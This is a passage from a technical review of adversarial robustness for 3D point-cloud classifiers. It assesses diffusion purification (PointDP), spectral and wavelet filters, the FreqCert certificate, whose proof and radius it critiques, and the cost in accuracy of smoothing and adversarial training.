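The paper's summary reports a 100% attack success rate against both defences. GvG-PointNet++ is effectively broken, but the attacks reach 100% against it only at the larger per-coordinate limits. The L2 attacks left at least 2.1% of shapes correctly classified.

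Sun and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. Their best PointNet, which replaced max pooling with a learned pooling step based on sorting, kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks computed against the defended network. Purifiers often score above 80% in static tests, but those tests don't target the defense.

### PointDP and the limits of adaptive tests

PointDP is a purifier based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic shapes by removing a little of it at a time. The defence first adds random noise to the suspect cloud:

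$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_a$ is the suspect cloud, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and α sets the proportion of each. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, while a shape's energy is mostly at low frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps and fills in detail typical of its training shapes, guided by a code that another network computes from the suspect cloud. PointDP applies only the first 10 steps of a 200-step noise schedule, so the overall shape largely survives.

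Sun and colleagues designed two kinds of adaptive attack. One pushes the guiding code away from the code of the clean shape. The other, BPDA-PGD, computes gradients through the denoising process. They also tried AdvPC, the query attacks, and EOT-AutoAttack, which averages gradients over random runs. With perturbations limited to 0.05 per coordinate, the accuracies (in %) were as follows.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN |
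|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| BPDA-PGD | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| EOT-AutoAttack | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| AdvPC | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| SPSA | 76.6 | 74.9 |
| Nattack | 75.2 | 74.4 |

The paper describes BPDA-PGD as the strongest adaptive attack, which would put PointNet's robust accuracy at 77.1%. But its table lists a lower figure, 69.9% under AdvPC, and a separate test with a static version of AdvPC gave 69.7%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so BPDA-PGD is probably noticeably weaker than the best possible attack.

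They also write that the query attacks are much less effective. On PointNet and DGCNN, however, both query attacks reduced accuracy more than BPDA-PGD did, which is what we would expect if PointDP masks gradients. But the gaps are small for a test of this size. To save computing time, the adaptive and query attacks ran on only 128 shapes, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

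Sun and colleagues concede that PointDP relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue that sufficiently sophisticated obfuscation can still be a good defence, because the many random steps are hard for an attacker to model. This argument concerns the attacks available in 2022, and they accept that a stronger attack could break PointDP. Zhou and colleagues later listed PointDP among the defences that remain susceptible to adaptive attacks because they lack a proof of robustness, but did not attack it themselves.

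### The missing tests of spectral filters

DUP-Net and PointDP have been tested against attackers who knew about them. LPF-Defense, the low-pass defence tested against GSDA++, and PWAVEP have no known results against such attackers.

Naderi and colleagues describe no attack that passes through their filter. Li and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier and the dataset, which they describe as the most threatening setting, but not to the purifier, and they report no attack optimised through PWAVEP. Liu and colleagues don't specify which network they attacked when they tested their low-pass defence, so their figures can't count as results against an adaptive attack either.

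Later comparisons by other groups do not fill this gap. Li and colleagues left LPF-Defense out of their tests, Zhou and colleagues compared their method with DUP-Net and IF-Defense, and Tang and colleagues ran MAT-Adv against the older filters. The fixed-budget attacks on IF-Defense in *PointDP* were static, and Sun and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to lower IF-Defense's accuracy further.

Adaptive attacks on all three defences look feasible with the methods that broke DUP-Net. The discontinuous steps in LPF-Defense are outlier removal and the assignment of points to grid directions. If an attacker holds both constant, the filter is a linear operation on the radii, with a simple gradient. To handle the random duplication of points, the attacker only needs to average over several runs.

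AOF already has most of what an attacker would need to target the filter in Liu and colleagues' defence, because its loss includes the classifier's error on the low-pass shape, with a weight of 0.25. Raising that weight to 1 and using the defender's cut-off would turn AOF into an attack through the filter, although it would not account for changes to the graph.

PWAVEP uses the classifier's gradient to choose which points to filter or delete, so its steps are harder to imitate. But it leaves the coefficients of 922 of the 1,024 points unchanged. If the network were equally sensitive to every point, an attacker who used only those 922 would keep about 95% of the gain. The true figure would be lower because PWAVEP picks the most influential points. An attacker could respond by penalising high scores on the points that matter, much as the attack on GvG-PointNet++ kept the centre predictions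 accurate.

### FreqCert's guarantee

A proof of robustness would hold whatever the attacker knows, and it wouldn't require testing any attacks. FreqCert, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is meant to certify a classifier's answer, which means proving that no perturbation up to a given L2 size can change it.

1. It builds the neighbour graph and finds the 128 lowest-frequency patterns. Each point's dominant frequency is the pattern with the largest squared value at that point.
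2. It divides the 128 frequencies into 32 bands of four.
3. For each band it draws 128 of the 1,024 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency lies near the band's centre. Each draw is a "slice", and a point can belong to several slices.
4. A classifier trained on such slices labels each one, and the majority decides.

FreqCert works with frequencies but does not smooth the points. Its slices contain the points' original coordinates, so any jitter in the chosen points reaches the classifier.

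The guarantee rests on the vote. To change the outcome, an attacker has to spoil many slices, which is supposed to require changing the dominant frequencies of many points. The certified radius is

$$R^*=\frac{\Delta\lambda\,\sqrt K}{8}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p+1}g_{(i)}^2\Big)^{1/2}\qquad p=\Big\lfloor\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\Big\rfloor\qquad \alpha=\Big\lfloor\frac{m-1}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

Here K = 128 is the number of frequencies kept, and Δλ is the gap between eigenvalues at the edge of the kept band. There are m = 32 slices, so α, the number of slices the method can supposedly tolerate losing, is 15. The largest number of slices that share a point is κ. The margin $g_i$ measures how far a point's dominant frequency is from the centre of another band, and the sum runs over the p + 1 smallest margins.

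The proof has a serious gap between its claim that a small perturbation keeps every point in the same slices and its conclusion that no slice's prediction changes. An L2 perturbation can move every point in the cloud, so a slice may contain the same 128 points as before, all in slightly different places. The classifier that labels the slice is an ordinary network, and the proof places no bound on how much its scores can change when coordinates move. At best, the theorem guarantees which points each slice contains. Guaranteeing the prediction would also require such a bound.

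Voting works better against attackers who add or delete a few points, because each change affects only the slices that contain the point. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier certified defences, PointGuard and PointCert, that use voting this way. Shifting every point slightly can affect all 32 slices. The count of 15 spare slices also assumes that all 32 vote correctly before the attack. If only 20 do, spoiling four is enough for a tie.

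The radius itself appears to contain an algebra error. In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues show that a point can change its dominant frequency only if it moves by at least $g_i\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt K)$. When they add up these distances, $\sqrt K$ moves from the denominator to the numerator. The sum actually supports a radius of

$$\frac{\Delta\lambda}{4\sqrt K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p+1}g_{(i)}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

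which is smaller than the printed one by a factor of K/2, or 64. The minimum distance for a single point is doubtful as well. Its proof uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. It also treats the graph's patterns as fixed while the points move.

The reported certified radii are small. Certified accuracy, the share of test shapes that are correctly classified and certified at a given radius, reaches zero near 0.12 on ModelNet40. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by less than 0.004. In the DUP-Net tests, the static attack on an undefended PointNet needed an average perturbation of 0.77, more than six times as large. If the plotted radii come from the printed formula, correcting the factor of 64 would reduce 0.12 to about 0.002.

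FreqCert still certified more than randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a vote. Randomised smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02. But the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the radius of a typical normalised object, which would make most shapes unrecognisable. Less noise might have worked better.

The certified accuracies of PointNet and DGCNN typically differ by less than 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method suits any network. A small difference would also be expected because the radius does not depend on any property of the classifier.

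FreqCert does better in tests with actual attacks, keeping over 70% accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 1.0. At a budget of 1.25, it scored 78.9% with PointNet, against 74.8% for DUP-Net and 74.1% for IF-Defense. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether PGD's gradients passed through the defences. DUP-Net's score suggests they did not, because Sun and colleagues' adaptive attack had reduced its accuracy to zero with a mean L2 distance of 1.62.

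## What smoothing costs in accuracy

A defender usually can't tell which shapes an attacker has altered, so the filter has to run on all of them. If one shape in a thousand is adversarial, raising accuracy on those shapes from 0% to 85% adds 0.085 percentage points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 0.1 points on the remaining shapes outweighs that gain. Mistakes on attacked shapes may do more harm than other mistakes, but the defence must still lose little accuracy on unaltered shapes.

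### The reported figures

The table gives clean accuracies in %. The first three columns are for ModelNet40. LPF1 trains only on smoothed shapes, and LPF2 also trains on the originals.

| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, ScanObjectNN | PointNet, ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naderi and colleagues** | | | | | |
| None | 88.39 | 89.58 | 91.22 | 79.17 | 94.16 |
| LPF1 | 84.87 | 76.17 | 91.38 | 75.56 | 91.88 |
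| LPF2 | 91.78 | 90.92 | 93.29 | 79.00 | 94.48 |
| SOR | 87.83 | 87.02 | 88.67 | 78.49 | 94.32 |
| DUP-Net | 87.69 | 85.72 | 54.05 | 73.67 | 91.07 |
| IF-Defense | 84.36 | 88.97 | 89.17 | 76.41 | 93.34 |
| Adversarial training (Shift-L2) | 88.18 | 89.14 | 90.18 | – | – |
| **Liu and colleagues** | | | | | |
| None | 89.2 | 91.9 | 92.2 | – | – |
| Low-pass training | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | – | – |
| **Ji and colleagues** | | | | | |
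| None | 87.64 | 89.30 | 89.38 | – | – |
| SOR | 86.95 | 88.57 | 88.57 | – | – |
| IF-Defense | 85.33 | 87.52 | 87.88 | – | – |
| Hybrid training | 88.57 | 89.75 | 89.47 | – | – |
| All three combined | 87.36 | 88.65 | 87.97 | – | – |

LPF1 lowers accuracy by 2.3 to 13.4 points in four of the five combinations of network and dataset. LPF2 raises it in four of the five. Liu and colleagues, who also train on a mixture, find almost no change in accuracy. In their tests of two newer networks, accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.0% for Point Transformer and fell from 94.5% to 94.1% for PointMLP. The largest of their five differences is equivalent to about ten of the 2,468 test shapes.

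The purifiers usually lower clean accuracy. Across the eight networks that Ji and colleagues tested, IF-Defense lowered it by 1.8 points on average. SOR lowered it by 0.7 points on average across seven of them. That average excludes PointConv, whose listed clean accuracy with SOR, 72.12%, is probably a copying error. It exactly matches PointConv's figure under the drop attack and is well below its figures under several other attacks. Li and colleagues report that PWAVEP, their wavelet purifier, lowers clean accuracy by about 1%.

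Naderi and colleagues also varied the filter width S, which keeps more detail as it increases, for PointNet on ModelNet40. Training on smoothed shapes alone gave lower accuracy than ordinary training up to S = 20, but higher at S = 50 and S = 100. Training on the mixture gave higher accuracy than ordinary training at every S, with a peak at S = 20.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

LPF1 on PointNet++ is more accurate under Shift-L2 than on clean shapes, probably because only the attacked shapes were filtered. Naderi and colleagues say they used the original test shapes for the curve over S, but they don't say which they used for the clean column of their main tables. The curve at S = 20 agrees with the tables, though. In both, smoothed-only training is less accurate than ordinary training, and mixed training is more accurate. The clean column therefore almost certainly comes from unfiltered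 shapes too.

Naderi and colleagues also report higher F1 scores on ShapeNet under attack than on clean shapes. LPF1 scores 74.2% on clean shapes and higher under every attack except Drop-200. Even LPF2's score rises, from 86.6% on clean shapes to 89.7% under Add-HD.

Assessing a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy requires both figures for the same system. For LPF1 on PointNet++, each of the two possible systems is missing one of them.

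| | Clean shapes | Shapes under Shift-L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 76.17% | Not reported |
| Filter on | Not reported | 83.31% |

A defender could get both reported accuracies only by knowing which shapes were adversarial. The same applies to LPF2, so its higher clean accuracy doesn't show that smoothing preserves accuracy. LPF1's clean accuracy was lower, but its network was trained only on smoothed shapes, so the result isn't evidence that smoothing reduces accuracy.

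The attack results give a rough estimate of the missing figure. If attacks rarely raise accuracy, a filtered system should be at least as accurate on clean shapes as it is under the attack it handles best. The table compares that accuracy under attack with the accuracy of the undefended network, and the difference is the largest drop in accuracy that smoothing could cause.

| Network and dataset | No defence, clean | LPF1, best under attack | Largest cost | LPF2, best under attack | Largest cost |
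|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 88.39% | 85.13% | 3.3 | 87.32% | 1.1 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 89.58% | 83.59% | 6.0 | 86.87% | 2.7 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 91.22% | 86.99% | 4.2 | 88.65% | 2.6 |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 79.17% | 76.94% | 2.2 | 77.97% | 1.2 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | 94.16% | 91.23% | 2.9 | 94.32% | None |

On this estimate, LPF2 with the filter always on lowers accuracy by less than 3 points and may even raise it. Most of LPF1's 13.4-point loss on PointNet++ would come from the mismatch between training and test shapes. These limits could be off by a few points, because the assumption behind them sometimes fails. DUP-Net's accuracy on ShapeNet is also up to 2.1 points higher under attack than on clean shapes, and it is higher for all four attacks that move or add points.

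It is also unclear whether Liu and colleagues applied their filter when measuring clean accuracy. They describe filtering only the adversarial shapes at test time, and report clean accuracy on the whole test set without mentioning a filter. Li and colleagues ran PWAVEP on both clean and attacked shapes, so their loss of about 1% in clean accuracy and their robust accuracies were measured on the same system.

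### Comparing the gains with other baselines

LPF2's 3.4-point gain on PointNet is surprisingly large. It would raise PointNet's accuracy above the 90.7% that Wang and colleagues list for an ordinary PointNet++, which was designed to improve on PointNet. Part of the gain comes from PointNet's low baseline accuracy.

| Network | Naderi and colleagues, no defence | Undefended accuracy elsewhere | LPF2 |
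|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.39% | 87.64% to 89.2% | 91.78% |
| PointNet++ | 89.58% | 89.30% to 91.9% | 90.92% |
| DGCNN | 91.22% | 89.38% to 92.9% | 93.29% |

The lowest figures elsewhere come from Ji and colleagues, who trained without data augmentation. Compared with the accuracies Wang and colleagues list, LPF2's advantage shrinks to 0.2 points on PointNet++ and 0.4 on DGCNN. Training settings could explain gaps that small. On PointNet, the advantage is still 2.6 points.

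Liu and colleagues trained on a similar mixture of shapes and started from a stronger PointNet, with 89.2% accuracy, but saw no improvement. They used a different filter, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, it suggests that the gain Naderi and colleagues saw depends on something specific to their training, such as the number of training steps or the way their method resamples points.

### When fine detail is predictive but fragile

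The main theoretical argument for a trade-off comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras and colleagues. They distinguish features that a small perturbation can't reverse from features that help classification but are easy to reverse. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version of their example with convenient numbers.

Each object belongs to class y = 1 or y = −1, with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed:

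$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{10\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right)$$

With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 54% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 1,000 or −1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is close to 100% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate.

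An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift each weak mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which reverses the sign of the sum and makes the first classifier wrong almost every time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign, and the second classifier stays at 90% accuracy.

No other classifier can escape this choice, because the shifted weak features of one class look exactly like the unaltered weak features of the other. Consider objects whose weak features point to class −1. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers 1 when $x_0=1$, and b the same probability when $x_0=-1$. Then

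$$\text{error on unaltered objects of class }{-1}=0.1a+0.9b$$

$$\text{accuracy on attacked objects of class }1=0.9a+0.1b$$

A classifier's accuracy under this attack is at most nine times its error rate on clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore keep no more than 9% under attack, and one with 95% can keep no more than 45%. Robust accuracy can reach 90% only if clean accuracy is 90% or lower.

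The smoothing hypothesis treats overall shape as the robust feature and fine detail as the fragile features, which the filter removes. Adversarial training can have the same effect. *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (2020) cites a lemma of Tsipras and colleagues that, in a model with these two kinds of feature, training on worst-case perturbations gives the fragile ones a weight of zero. In one experiment, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training on a few robust features gave better robustness than adversarial training. This supports the general idea of removing fragile features before training, provided that the defender can identify them.

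### When fine detail is noise

If fine detail carries no information about the class, a network can still learn accidental patterns in it from a limited training set. Removing the detail then acts as regularisation by preventing the network from fitting those patterns.

Suppose one useful feature has a mean of 2 or −2, depending on the class, and 1,000 other features are pure noise, all with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier weights each feature by its average product with the class label over the training examples. With 100 examples, each noise feature gets a weight of about 0.1 in size by chance. Together the noise features add a variance of 10 to the score, while the useful feature contributes a mean of 4 or −4 and a variance of 4. Accuracy is about 86%, and deleting the noise features raises it to 98%. With 10,000 training examples, the noise features' weights are so small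 that deleting them makes almost no difference.

ModelNet40 has 9,843 training shapes in 40 categories, about 246 per category on average, so some benefit of this kind is plausible. Irregularities from random point sampling are one source of such noise.

The published results fit these two cases only loosely. The best evidence for the noise case is the curve over S, where PointNet trained only on mildly smoothed shapes classified the original shapes more accurately than PointNet trained on the originals. The mismatch between training and test shapes should have lowered its accuracy. But at S = 100 the filter hardly smooths the shapes, so the resampling of points may explain the improvement.

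The accuracy losses from LPF1 at S = 20 look more like the predictive case, but the mismatch could account for much of them. LPF2 and the defence of Liu and colleagues are poor tests of either case because both keep the original shapes in the training set, so the network can still learn from their detail. IF-Defense and PWAVEP do reduce accuracy, but this may be because purified shapes differ from the ordinary shapes the classifier was trained on, rather than because they lack information.

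A cleaner experiment would train and test on shapes smoothed by the same amount, and compare the result with ordinary training on the same number of point clouds for the same number of steps. If accuracy fell steadily as S decreased, that would mean the deleted detail was predictive.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness appears when the attacker's budget is large enough to cancel the weak signal. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.05, the means of the weak features fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but their sum is still five standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the same classifier is both accurate and robust.

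The amount of training data can also matter. Tsipras and colleagues discuss another theoretical setting, in which a classifier trained on unlimited data can be both robust and accurate. In that setting, robustness lowers accuracy only when there are too few training examples.

Another reply is that people recognise objects well without being fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, takes this as a sign that people don't use fragile features. It leaves open whether the trade-off is fundamental or due to the limits of current methods. The reply is weaker for point clouds, because people are not always more accurate than networks. DGCNN, for example, did better than people on the shapes that Fu and colleagues built from cubes.

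According to the review, researchers have left the distinction between robust and non-robust features vague. This is a particular problem for smoothing, because a filter sorts features by frequency, not by how easily an attacker can reverse them. A cup's handle has sharp, high-frequency edges, but an attacker who can move each point by 0.02 can't remove a handle that sticks out by 0.3. Flattening the handle therefore lowers accuracy without adding robustness. A slight bend in a surface is low-frequency and passes through the filter, even though a small perturbation can reverse it. Smoothing can therefore reduce accuracy more than the theory requires.

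### Which shapes bear the cost

Smoothing should reduce accuracy most where a small part separates two categories, as a handle separates a cup from a bowl. By a rough calculation, a handle 12° thick as seen from the cup's centre corresponds to about half a wave at degree 15. The filter in LPF-Defense keeps 75% of the amplitude at that degree when S = 20, 17% when S = 8 and less than 0.1% when S = 4. The chosen setting leaves such a handle mostly intact, which may be one reason the loss of accuracy looks small.

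Naderi and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual categories, so the closest substitute is their precision and recall on ShapeNet. Recall is the share of a category's shapes that the network identifies.

| PointNet on clean ShapeNet shapes | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 94.32% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 96.3% |
| IF-Defense | 93.34% | 85.6% | 82.2% | 92.7% |
| LPF1 | 91.88% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 77.9% |
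| LPF2 | 94.48% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 93.4% |

LPF1 is only 2.4 points less accurate than SOR, a difference of 15 shapes out of 616, but its recall is 18.4 points lower. This is possible if recall is averaged over the eight categories, in which case the net losses across categories add up to 147 points. A net loss of 15 shapes can produce that total only if most of them belong to categories with about ten test shapes each, or if larger losses in rare categories are offset by gains in common ones. Overall accuracy would hide nearly all of this harm. The clean shapes in this comparison were still not filtered, so it shows how a network that has never seen fine detail performs, not how a fully filtered system would.

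The results don't show that smoothing helps real scans more than CAD models, even though scans contain sensor noise. On ScanObjectNN, LPF2 scores 0.17 points below the undefended PointNet. The percentages suggest a test set of 581 objects, in which case LPF2 classifies one fewer object correctly than the undefended model, and LPF1 classifies 21 fewer. The standard error for a test set of that size is about 1.7 points, so a small gain or loss from LPF2 would not be detectable. Scans also have missing surfaces, which smoothing does not restore.

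In medical images, for example, fine detail matters in itself. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports that a low-pass filter restored much of the accuracy that models analysing microscope images of tissue had lost to an attack. But the filter also blurred the images to a degree that the paper describes as clinically unacceptable.

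### The cost of adversarial training

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites many reports of this. It also cites a comparison of 18 image networks in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable.

The losses reported for point clouds are smaller. In tests by Naderi and colleagues, training on Shift-L2 attacks lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on PointNet, 0.4 on PointNet++ and 1.0 on DGCNN. But it gave PointNet++ and DGCNN little protection even against Shift-L2, under which both stayed below 21% accuracy. PAGN, which trains on several types of perturbation, protected PointNet much better against that attack and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

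Ji and colleagues' hybrid training raised clean accuracy on PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv by an average of 0.8 points, but lowered it on their other four networks by an average of 2.7 points. For those other four, some of the hybrid training results are identical to the IF-Defense results, so the losses may not be reliable. If the gains are real, adversarial examples can also be useful extra training data, and smoothing is not the only method that can raise clean accuracy.

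Training with smoothing takes less computation than adversarial training. At 74 milliseconds per shape, filtering all 9,843 ModelNet40 training shapes once takes about 12 minutes. Computing a Shift-L2 attack on each shape would take 49 million gradient steps, at the 5,000 steps per shape that Naderi and colleagues used for their test attacks. Ji and colleagues also name the computation needed for training as the main drawback of their hybrid method. After training, smoothing is slower, because LPF-Defense adds 74 milliseconds per shape while an adversarially trained network classifies at its normal speed.
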